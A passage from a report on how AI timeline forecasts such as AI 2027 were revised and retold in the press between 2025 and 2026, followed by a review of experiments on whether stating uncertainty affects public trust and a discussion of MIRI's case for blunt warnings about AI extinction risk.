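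titotal was right that the model looked more solid than it was, since repairing it helped to move a forecast by two years. However, the authors themselves trusted it less than their graphs suggested. The two published versions of the model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030, because he allowed for missing factors and for the whole framework being wrong. That adjustment of two or three years was an important hedge, and readers who took their dates from the simulations missed it.

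### How a forecast came to be "delayed"

In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote on social media that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. He added that his timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now a bit longer still, "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". His median was now about two years later than it had been in April.

Marcus announced in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the forecast had collapsed. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was "frankly pissed that he was sold a bill of goods". The phrase is Marcus's, so it may overstate how Krishnan felt. If Krishnan felt cheated, he must have taken 2027 for a firm prediction. *AI 2027* had never made one, though its title made that an easy mistake.

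More confusion followed when the group released a new forecasting model at the end of December. The AI Futures Project complained about three kinds of error in articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror. Some journalists implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Some compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a date from the new model, as if both were the same kind of estimate. Some attributed to Kokotajlo a date calculated from Lifland's assumptions, which the group's website displayed by default.

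The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* accurately calls 2027 the "most likely year" and mentions Kokotajlo's uncertainty. But it also describes the forecast as delayed and gives 2034 as the revised prediction for superintelligence, so a reader who compares those years will see a seven-year delay. Each author's own median for AGI moved much less. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's moved from 2028 to December 2030, about two and a half years, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035, about three and a half. The article also mentions "about a three-year delay", which is close to these figures, but doesn't explain how that fits with 2027 and 2034.

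Comparing a mode with a median can make a forecast seem to have moved later when the forecaster hasn't changed her mind. The invented forecast has its mode in 2029 and its median at the end of 2033. If the forecaster publishes the mode one year and the median the next, a reporter may well write that she has pushed the date back by more than four years.

The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame, writing that "we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". It added a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of AI 2027 and changed the website to display Kokotajlo's assumptions by default. Lifland told AXRP that the title had helped draw more attention to the date than the authors had expected. Some readers were annoyed when 2027 turned out not to be the median. Lifland still thought that many people had moved their views in the right direction, since the authors'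 main message was that AGI *could* come soon.

### Nineteen months of revisions

In April 2026, the authors began moving their dates earlier again. The changes concern three separate milestones. An *automated coder* exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A *superhuman AI researcher* is the equivalent for the company's research staff. *Top-expert-level AI* is what the authors call AGI. Dates in the table are medians unless marked with a probability.

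| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Top-expert-level AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | Top-expert-level AI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | Top-expert-level AI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Top-expert-level AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
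| April 2026 | Top-expert-level AI | about 1.5 years earlier than in January | about 1.5 years earlier than in January |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 | later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | likely during 2027 | likely during 2027 |
| November 2026 | Top-expert-level AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 (all authors) | 35–65% chance before 2028 (all authors) |

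Kokotajlo's forecast for an automated coder moved by about two years between August and January 2026. Comparing his November 2027 date from August with his December 2030 date from January would suggest a three-year shift, but the later date is for top-expert-level AI rather than an automated coder.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change mostly to new measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. They now thought this length doubled every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thought an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one, because one new model had impressed him. With steady growth and his doubling time of four months, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

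In August the group tried a different method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), estimating how much AI speeds up software engineers and extrapolating the gain, which is the speed multiple minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that AI currently makes engineers twice as fast, a gain of 1. He thought the gain doubled every five months and that an automated coder would require a gain of 19, or 20 times the unaided speed. That takes a little over four doublings, so the simple version of the method gives May 2028. The group found it somewhat encouraging that this method, the older one and a third based on company revenue all gave similar dates.

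The August forecasts also came with wide 80% intervals. Kokotajlo's interval for the automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. A journalist who reported only Lifland's median, January 2030, would have left out that 43-year range.

Less than three months later, Lifland thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. He had given even an automated coder only a 10% chance by June 2027, so in August he might have given the researcher about 20% by the end of that year. A jump from 20% to more than 50% doesn't prove that he was badly calibrated. Of 100 claims that a calibrated forecaster rates at 20%, 20 come true. Up to 40 of them can rise to 50% at some point, because half of those 40 will then come true. By the same reasoning, the November forecast could later fall sharply. Of 100 claims that a calibrated forecaster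 rates at 60%, 40 fail, so up to 50 of them can later drop to 20%.

### The surprise of November 2026

The biggest reason for the November change was METR's report on Anthropic. METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and published the report on 5 November. They estimated that Anthropic's progress in October 2026 was about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

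Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a second range from the same report. Scores on an index of tests had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This range is narrower because it covers only the statistical error in the trend. The wider range is METR's overall judgement, which includes its doubts about how much it can infer from the scores.

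According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and so might exaggerate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look fast by comparison. But progress could accelerate further as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic had the right to censor the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so the public has to trust METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal, and the effect of this on the estimate can't be expressed as a numerical range.

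METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had forecast less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

This would be much less surprising at the low end of METR's range. If the true acceleration were 1.3 times and AI still accounted for 80% of it, AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who also studies how much AI speeds up AI research, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's range therefore includes both a result that at least one well-informed person had predicted and results far beyond anything likely under the authors' model.

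A surprising measurement gives a forecaster reason to doubt the measurement as well as her forecast. Suppose she gives a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more. She thinks METR would report "around twice" 80% of the time if the speed-up were that large, and 10% of the time if it were smaller. After reading the report, she should raise her 4% to only 25%. If she had started at 15%, because she suspected that her model was missing something, she should end at about 59%. The 4% came from the authors' model rather than their overall judgement, so they could reasonably update further than that figure alone would justify. They looked for the reason the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

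Their calculations mostly supported 2027, but the dates spanned more than a year. The old model, restricted to futures that matched a speed-up of 1.7, gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. METR's findings surprised Mowshowitz less than they surprised the authors, and he changed his views only slightly. He thought anyone who needed to change their views a lot had probably been wrong beforehand.

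### What the retellings kept

The press reported METR's range more faithfully than it had the medians behind AI 2027, at least below the headlines. Infobae's headline says without qualification that Anthropic's models advance at double their earlier speed, and 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* has the heading "AI is now building AI twice as fast". Both give the range of 1.3 to 3 in the text, as does Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. 80,000 Hours also mentions that the estimate covers only tasks that people can easily measure. However, its heading makes a different claim from METR's, because the doubling includes progress that did not come from AI's help.

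The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the narrower interval for test scores under the words "Pace of progress has doubled", which could lead readers to think METR was surer of the overall pace than it was. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) opens with "around twice as quickly". It also quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

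Several writers changed the meaning of METR's numbers. METR had said only that figures near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it, which doesn't rule out 1.2 or 3.5. Infobae, Diario Popular and 80,000 Hours presented the two numbers as limits on the true figure. Mowshowitz quotes METR's sentence in full, but his own summary labels the range "CI", for confidence interval, a term METR had used only for the test scores.

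Caveats about weak evidence were more easily dropped. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Diario Popular's paragraph about the polls calls them informal but omits METR's judgement.

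Half a dozen retellings are too few to show how often journalists drop caveats, but the contrast with AI 2027 suggests that the placement of a caveat matters. METR gave its range immediately after its estimate, where a journalist copying the estimate would easily see it. Readers had to look well beyond the title of AI 2027 to find the medians behind it.

Research on health news supports this. In 2014, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared British universities' press releases with the scientific papers they described and with the resulting news stories. The news stories were much more likely to exaggerate when the press release had exaggerated too. The study was observational, so it doesn't prove that press releases caused the exaggeration, but it suggests that many caveats disappear before a journalist gets involved. In experiments published in 2019, Lewis Bott and colleagues found that caveats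 in science news made readers more cautious without making them less interested. If that is also true of AI news, journalists gain little by cutting caveats.

The philosopher Stefan Schubert calls the loss of qualifications in retelling "hedge drift". He points out that an author can benefit from it, because the bold version attracts attention and the author can defend the careful version when someone objects. The AI Futures Project benefited from the bold version of its forecast, whether or not it meant to. But it has also publicly corrected people who overstated its confidence, which it would have little reason to do if it wanted only attention.

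### A confident title and a confident dismissal

The title had advantages. A story with dates lets people check how fast events are moving, which a story set "in the coming years" would not, and the authors have done so. In April 2026 they thought progress was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in August they put it at 70–90%. After METR's report, they calculated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. These comparisons measure somewhat different things, and the last depends on METR's uncertain estimate for a single company.

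AI 2027 could have kept its story and dates without putting a year in the title, or printed its authors' medians directly beneath the title. As it was, people were calling the forecast a failure in November 2025, more than a year before 2027 began. The authors then named 2027 again in the title of their November 2026 post, this time after the words "looks like". That title leaves out the condition that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so if somebody does, many people will remember the post as another failed prediction.

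Marcus also dropped one of his own hedges. When AI 2027 came out, he called it a conceivable scenario with "some very small probability" of happening exactly as described. That was fair, since its authors also thought that many of the details were individually unlikely. By November 2025, he was writing that "AGI is NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term, and never was". Doubts about the exact scenario don't justify that claim, because AGI could arrive before January 2029 in many ways that look nothing like AI 2027.

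Marcus treated Kokotajlo's revised forecast as official confirmation, writing that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't come this decade. This was technically true if Kokotajlo's median fell after the decade ended, but "probably" hid how far apart their views were. Kokotajlo's revision still left roughly even odds of AGI by around 2030, and the forecast of his that Ord described gave a 27% chance by 2028.

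METR's report concerns the pace of improvement at one company on well-specified tasks, so it doesn't prove Marcus wrong, and AGI may well not exist by January 2029. If he had given AGI a 10% chance by that date, he could now raise it to 20% without embarrassment. But he said it was never coming, so he would have to retract that claim to raise his estimate.

An official who read only headlines would have heard that AGI was due in 2027, then that this was a fantasy, then that the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 after all. Over the same nineteen months, Kokotajlo's median for top-expert-level AI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 and back to around 2028.

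## Do people trust forecasters less for admitting uncertainty?

Some readers of AI 2027 felt misled because they hadn't noticed how unsure the forecasters were. Forecasters could state their doubts more prominently, but many experts fear that this would make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) quotes the US National Academies' view that "as a rule, people dislike uncertainty" as an example of the conventional wisdom.

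In experiments, people seldom think less of an expert for giving a range, although a few ways of admitting doubt do lower trust. But most of the experiments concern present facts or short-term forecasts, such as unemployment figures and football scores, so they are weaker evidence about forecasts of transformative AI.

*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies that compared messages with and without stated uncertainty. On average, stating uncertainty made no difference to trust in the source, and 23 of the studies found no effect. The other five suggest that it sometimes affects trust. If it never did, and each study had the usual 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of five or more finding an effect would be only about 1%.

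The average effect on trust can also be zero because people react in opposite ways. The 2019 review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes early research on presenting environmental health risks as ranges. Between 25% and 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

### A range costs less trust than a vague warning

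In van der Bles and colleagues' first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text put the number of unemployed people at 1,484,000. One group saw only this number. Another group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

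The researchers ran three more online experiments, with a total of 4,249 participants, and combined the results. The table gives effects in standard deviations, which measure how much individual answers vary. An effect of 0.2 is small. It means that a random member of the more trusting group will report more trust than a random member of the other group about 56% of the time. With an effect of 0.5, this rises to 64%.

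| Compared with giving only the number | Adding a range | Adding a verbal warning |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number and left trust in the source almost unchanged, while a verbal warning about uncertainty lowered both. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found that ranges had much the same effect when they gave 10,519 people statistics about COVID-19 (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*).

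Readers may have had good reason to react worse to the warning than to the range. The range showed that the unemployment figure was probably right to within 5%, but "somewhat higher or lower" could mean an error of 5% or 30%. People who imagined a larger error would sensibly trust the number less. An exploratory analysis of the fourth experiment supports this explanation, since the loss of trust depended on how uncertain people thought the number was.

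If the explanation is right, a wide range should reduce trust more than a narrow one, but the evidence for this is weak. Doubling the width of the range, or changing "somewhat" to "a lot", made no clear difference. Halving the width, or writing "slightly", raised trust a little. The researchers suggest that without context people couldn't tell whether a range was wide. Readers can probably judge a range of years more easily, so a forecast of AGI "between 2028 and 2060" may seem vague to them even if a range of unemployment figures doesn't.

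The format used to express uncertainty sometimes affected trust. In the third experiment, readers trusted a reported fall in unemployment of "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" about as much as one of "116,000". They trusted "116,000 (±99,000)" noticeably less, though it gives the same information. In the fourth experiment, which used migration figures, neither format significantly lowered trust, so there is only weak evidence that forecasters should prefer one to the other.

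Adding only the word "estimated" did not reduce readers' trust, but it also did not make them think the number was any less certain. A forecaster who writes that AGI will arrive in "an estimated seven years" may therefore keep her readers' trust only because they haven't noticed her uncertainty.

The researchers also ran an experiment in a real article on the BBC News website in October 2019. Each reader saw one of three versions, which said that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, to "an estimated 3.9%", or to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 who answered a short survey, those who saw the range thought the figure slightly more uncertain, but they trusted it and the statisticians just as much. Readers generally rated the statisticians above 5 out of 7 for trustworthiness, but AI forecasters can't assume they start with as much goodwill.

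### Uncertain advice and advisers who sound unsure

An unemployment figure describes something that has already happened, so experiments on sports betting come closer to forecasting. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants in total. In most of them, participants predicted basketball or baseball results and could earn money for being right. They received advice before each prediction and rated its quality. The researchers took the advice from betting markets, so it was always good, but they varied its wording.

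The next table draws on Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) and on *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), an economist's post that quotes the results at length.

| Wording | Rating compared with the same advice without the hedge |
|---|---|
| "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win" | better |
| "There is about a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win" | better |
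| "I am X% confident that..." | the same |
| "The Chicago Cubs are more likely to win" | no worse |
| "The Chicago Cubs will probably win" | worse |
| "I am not sure, but I think the Chicago Cubs will win" | worse |

People preferred a forecast that gave one side a 57% chance of winning to a flat prediction, but they rated an adviser lower if she said she wasn't sure. Yet an adviser who gives a 57% chance is also very unsure who will win. Perhaps the number sounds like the result of a calculation, while "I am not sure" sounds as if she hasn't done one. People also disliked "probably", which is harder to explain. Vagueness can't be the only reason, because they accepted "more likely", which is no more exact.

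Gaertig and Simmons also had people choose between two advisers. When the first gave flat predictions and the second gave approximate chances, 82.4% chose the second. When the advisers swapped roles, only 16.2% chose the second.

Sports fans know that no one can be certain who will win, so a flat prediction may have sounded foolish to them. Readers who know little about AI may not realise that flat predictions about AGI are just as foolish. People also liked stated odds more when the odds were higher, so a forecaster who gives 95% can expect a warmer reception than one who gives 55%. The invented forecast at the start of this report gives a 40% chance of arrival by the end of 2031 and a 70% chance by the end of 2040. Both figures describe the same belief, but a forecaster who wants to sound expert has a reason to publish the second, even if her readers need to know about 2031.

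People can approve of an adviser without following her advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, tested whether people follow advice in 12 studies with 17,615 participants. Participants first made their own prediction, for example of the total points in a football game, and then saw a best guess from a statistical model or a person. Half saw only "45 points", and the other half also learned of a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose which prediction to submit for a cash bonus.

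In 11 of the 12 studies, people were more likely to follow advice if it came with a range, though the difference was not always statistically significant. If ranges had no effect, this would happen in at least 11 of 12 studies only about 0.3% of the time. The result did not depend on the quality of the advice, the width of the range or whether people knew the adviser's record. The effect isn't confined to sport, since one study asked about future deaths from COVID-19.

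Gaertig and Simmons suggest that a range helps people notice when their own guess is unreasonable. Someone who expects 70 points and sees a range of 30 to 60 has a reason to revise their guess. This would help AI forecasters less, because their honest ranges are so wide. A reader who expects AGI in 2050 won't see a reason to revise that guess in a range of 2028 to 2060. The range would mainly influence readers who think AGI is a year away and those who think it is impossible this century.

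Some readers also distrust advisers who seem too sure. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who tend to think things over rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The difference disappeared when the situation was highly certain. Advisers also seemed more expert if their confidence varied, which should encourage a forecaster who gives 90% to some claims about AI and 20% to others.

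### Admitting that the worst case has no limit

In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when scientists admit that their range may leave something out. A representative sample of Americans read a prediction about sea level rise. Some read only the most likely figure, some also read the worst case, and some read both the best and worst cases.

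Giving both the best and worst cases increased trust in the scientists and acceptance of their message, but giving only the worst case did not. The benefit was small, with one measure 4.9 percentage points higher than in the group that saw only the most likely figure. The benefit held across political parties and education levels.

Half the participants then read another sentence: "Storm surge could make the impacts of sea level rise worse in unpredictable ways" (Stanford News, 2019). *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, the researchers' account of the research, reports that this admission undermined the benefit of giving the best and worst cases.

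The added sentence admitted that nobody could put a limit on the damage, but it also warned that the damage might be worse than predicted. The experiment can't separate these effects, so readers may have been reacting to more bad news rather than to the admission of uncertainty. A sentence saying that unknown factors could make things either better or worse would have been a better test.

AI forecasters often face this problem, because their models usually leave out something that matters. They could publish a model's dates with a warning that these might be wrong in unpredictable ways. Lifland instead accounted for his doubts about the AI 2027 model by giving a later median of his own, so readers had a figure they could use that reflected those doubts. The results on sea level suggest that readers might also have trusted the figure more in this form. But a forecaster can do this only if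 she can estimate how wrong her model might be. If she can't, she should say so and accept that she will be less persuasive.

### Do caveats protect a forecaster who turns out to be wrong?

The experiments described so far mostly measured trust before anyone knew the outcome. Caveats might affect trust more once readers learn that the forecast was wrong or that the forecaster has changed her mind.

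Weather forecasts are good for studying whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust, because people see the results within a day. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error*, had participants use overnight temperature forecasts to decide whether to salt icy roads. When the forecast errors were large, participants trusted the forecasts less and took precautions less often. Participants who also saw the probability of freezing made better decisions and lost less trust after errors. Someone who knows the probability can judge how seriously to take tonight's risk and is prepared for some warnings to be followed by mild nights.

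In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) studied a single large error. In November 2020, they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government announcement about a new COVID-19 vaccine. One group read that the vaccine was 60% effective and would "significantly drive down the infection rate". The other read that it was 50% to 70% effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate, and that the vaccine would "hopefully" reduce infections. Both groups then read about newer research that put the vaccine's effectiveness nearer 40%.

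The two groups trusted the government representative equally after the announcement, so admitting the uncertainty did not lower trust at first. After the bad news, both groups trusted the representative less, but trust fell further among those who had read the confident version, ending 0.34 standard deviations below the other group's. Their intention to be vaccinated also fell further, though the two groups' intentions differed only slightly after the news.

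The cautious announcement was also wrong, but less so, since 40% is 10 points below the bottom of its range and 20 points below the confident announcement's 60%. The cautious announcement also hedged several claims and gave a reason for the uncertainty. The experiment therefore can't show whether the range, the explanation or the word "hopefully" protected the government's reputation.

*When evidence changes* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2024) found a similar protective effect on trust in an experiment with 800 people. A fictitious health authority announced that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to heart inflammation, and the evidence later changed. According to Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), explaining the uncertainty did not erode trust and helped to maintain it after the evidence changed.

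Results from other fields vary. Batteux and colleagues cite research in which participants learned of a terrorist attack and then saw the forecasts made before it. Participants judged forecasters who had expressed uncertainty to be more credible and less to blame. In research on geological forecasts, unlikely events harmed forecasters who had expressed uncertainty about as much as those who had expressed certainty. In research on investment, people lost trust in forecasters who had ignored uncertainty and been wrong, but they kept their money in the investment.

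If 2027 passes without an intelligence explosion, people might react as the investors did, blaming the forecasters who named the year but taking the danger from AI as seriously as before. Or they might react as the readers of the vaccine announcement did, trusting the forecasters less and also becoming less willing to support precautions. An overconfident forecast would do much more damage in the second case.

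Timelines also get revised more than once and in both directions, as Kokotajlo's did, whereas the vaccine experiments each had one announcement and one correction. By the third change of date, readers may think the forecaster is honestly responding to evidence, or that she doesn't know what she is talking about. Publishing a wide range at the start should help, since a reader who saw "80% likely to arrive between 2027 and 2050" has less reason to be surprised when the median moves from 2028 to 2030.

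### Sounding sure when nobody checks

Forecasters who are often wrong have a motive to sound confident if their audience never finds out about their errors. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) examined this in *Cheap talk and credibility* with a game in which people guessed strangers' weights from photographs. Each player had an invented adviser whose average confidence was either about 95% or about 30%. Some advisers were right about five photographs in a row, and others were wrong about all five.

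The second of their two studies had 377 participants. Some learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, some never learned, and some could pay to find out. The table gives the adviser's average credibility rating, out of 5.

| What the player learned | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser was right | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| The adviser was wrong | 2.39 | 2.98 |
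| Nothing about accuracy | 3.54 | 3.20 |

When players could see the results, confidence raised an accurate adviser's rating only a little but lowered an inaccurate adviser's rating a lot. How far players moved their guesses towards the advice depended on whether the adviser had been right, and confidence had no clear effect. When players got no feedback, they rated confident advisers higher and moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's answer, compared with 60% for an unsure adviser's.

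These ratings give a rough idea of when an adviser benefits from bluffing. If everyone will see her results, she gains 0.14 points by sounding confident when she is right and loses 0.59 when she is wrong. To maximize her rating, she should sound confident only when she is more than 81% likely to be right. If nobody will see her results, she gains 0.34 points by sounding confident, however likely she is to be wrong.

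A forecaster with a 40% chance of being right loses about 0.30 points on average by sounding confident if people check, and gains 0.34 if they don't. Sounding confident therefore helps her on average if the chance that people check is below about 53%. These numbers come from a guessing game and shouldn't be applied literally to forecasts of AGI. But they explain why calibrated forecasts may do well in weather forecasting and badly in a field where results take ten years to arrive.

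The players who could buy feedback seem most like readers of AI forecasts, who can compare a forecaster's 2022 predictions with what happened, but only with some effort. Feedback cost one ticket in a prize lottery, and 44% of these players bought it at least once. Having a confident adviser made players less likely to buy it (35%, against 53% with an unsure adviser), even though feedback would have protected them most in that case.

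AI forecasts have the advantage that opponents such as Marcus check them for free. But opponents will look for misses and supporters for successes, so a reader who hears from only one side gets less reliable feedback than players received in the experiment. Published scores that cover all of a forecaster's predictions would be much better.

### Would the same be true of AI timelines?

Two recent experiments tested public reactions to AI forecasts, but neither varied how sure the forecast sounded. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) compared headlines about AI catastrophe with headlines about other harms and benefits. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave Americans different dates for the arrival of transformative AI, ranging from 2026 to 2060, and found little effect on support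 for policies to deal with it.

A direct test would give all participants the same median date for an AI milestone and vary whether they also saw a range or a statement that nobody really knows. Some participants would then imagine learning that the milestone had arrived early, and others would imagine that the date had passed without it. Imagined news is a poor substitute for waiting ten years, but Batteux and colleagues used the same method in their study of vaccines.

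Until someone does this, the results above apply to some parts of the problem better than others. People's preference for a number over "I am not sure" probably carries over to AGI forecasts, because it appeared across different sports and several kinds of numerical wording. The benefit of ranges is less certain, since the ranges in the experiments were usually much narrower than those for AGI. How well caveats protect forecasters after an error depends on whether people remember them. Participants in the vaccine experiment had read the caveats a few minutes earlier, but a reader in 2033 may remember only that a forecaster once said "2029", especially if newspapers left the caveats out.

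AI forecasters also disagree in public. In an experiment published in 1999, the psychologist Michael Smithson found that people preferred two sources that agreed on a vague answer to two that gave conflicting precise ones, and considered the conflicting sources less credible. If one expert gives AGI a 60% chance by 2030 and another gives 5%, the public may trust both less, however well each words her forecast. An individual forecaster can do little about this, though she can explain why her estimate differs from her colleague's.

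Experts may also lose trust by expressing doubt about something that the evidence has settled. The Microbiologist's *Changes in CDC communication undermine public trust in vaccines* reports that messages stressing uncertainty about vaccines lowered trust in the CDC, the American public health agency, and made people less willing to be vaccinated. The experiments with ranges tested a different kind of uncertainty, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict them. A range for unemployment describes a real limit of the data, while a general suggestion of doubt about vaccines can make well-supported findings seem shaky. For AI forecasters, the finding is a reason not to express doubts they don't have just to appear modest.

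Political or professional loyalties may matter more than any of this. Many people hear about AI timelines from someone who wants to regulate AI, sell it or mock the people who fear it, and they already have opinions of their own. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) predicted that stating uncertainty would reduce people's trust in a finding that fitted their beliefs. As the title indicates, they found that the effect depends on whether the finding fits what people believe. A reader who already expects AGI soon may therefore be disappointed by "2030, but possibly after 2050", while a sceptic may find the forecaster more reasonable for admitting the uncertainty.

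Van der Bles and colleagues looked for a similar effect in their experiment on migration and found no sign of it. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less than other people did, but giving a range affected both groups in the same way. However, the researchers asked only whether people approved of immigration, and the article they showed people reported both that net migration from the EU was still adding to the population and that it was at its lowest since 2013. Opponents of immigration could have found either confirmation or reassurance in this, so the experiment is weak evidence against an effect that depends on whether the news fits what people believe.

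If such an effect exists for AI, the average reaction will be a poor guide for a particular forecaster. Suppose publishing a wide range lowers trust by 0.3 points among people who already expect AGI soon and raises it by 0.3 among those who don't. In an evenly split audience, a survey would find no average effect. But a campaign group whose readers are nearly all alarmed would lose almost 0.3 points, and an adviser briefing sceptical officials would gain almost as much.

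## Should people who expect an AI catastrophe state it without qualification?

The experiments on trust mostly concern whether experts should admit they are unsure. Some people who work on AI safety are instead nearly sure that AI will kill everyone, and feel awkward about saying so. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks they should say it plainly. MIRI was one of the first organisations to work on the dangers of AI smarter than humans.

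In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares advises people to say what they believe about the dangers of AI, "loudly and often", even if they work in policy. He thinks listeners are quick to notice shame, and will treat the belief that AI could end humanity as embarrassing if the speaker seems embarrassed to hold it. Speakers can also point out that Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers in the field are worried.

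Soares explained in a footnote that his accusation of "cowardice" was about what people say, not their tone, and he accepted that apparent arrogance can cause a backlash. In a later online discussion, he added that nobody should pretend to find something obvious when they don't. He mainly criticized people who fear extinction but talk to officials about a milder danger because they expect it to be more acceptable. He compared this to seeing a car speed towards a cliff and suggesting a talk about "gravity risks" instead of shouting "stop".

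### How good is the evidence that bluntness works?

Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing they said was that future AIs might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

The guests had clearly misjudged this official. But the official already held the belief, so the story doesn't show that blunt speech persuades anyone. Soares has been collecting such anecdotes and can't share all the details, so readers don't know how many dinners went differently.

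The book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, provides somewhat better evidence. They asked roughly seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares also reports that most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and that no member of Congress who praised the book in private would do so in public. Nobody wrote a hedged version for comparison, so the praise may have been for the book's arguments as much as for its bluntness.

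Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be far more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and the governor vetoed it. The friend, who had helped write the bill, thought it was slightly too controversial. Soares thought it was too timid, because politicians saw it as a burden on an ordinary industry. Soares admits that the episode fits both views.

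Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, offered another explanation for the warmer reception in 2025, that AI had improved and frightened people. Soares replied that congressional staff had received him well in the summer of 2023, and that this was a large part of why he suggested the book. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to give similar officials blunt and cautious briefings in the same month.

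### If anyone builds it, everyone dies

Soares and Yudkowsky called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and add, "We do not mean that as hyperbole" (quoted in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*). Their full thesis, quoted in the hostile *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies to a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and today's understanding of AI.

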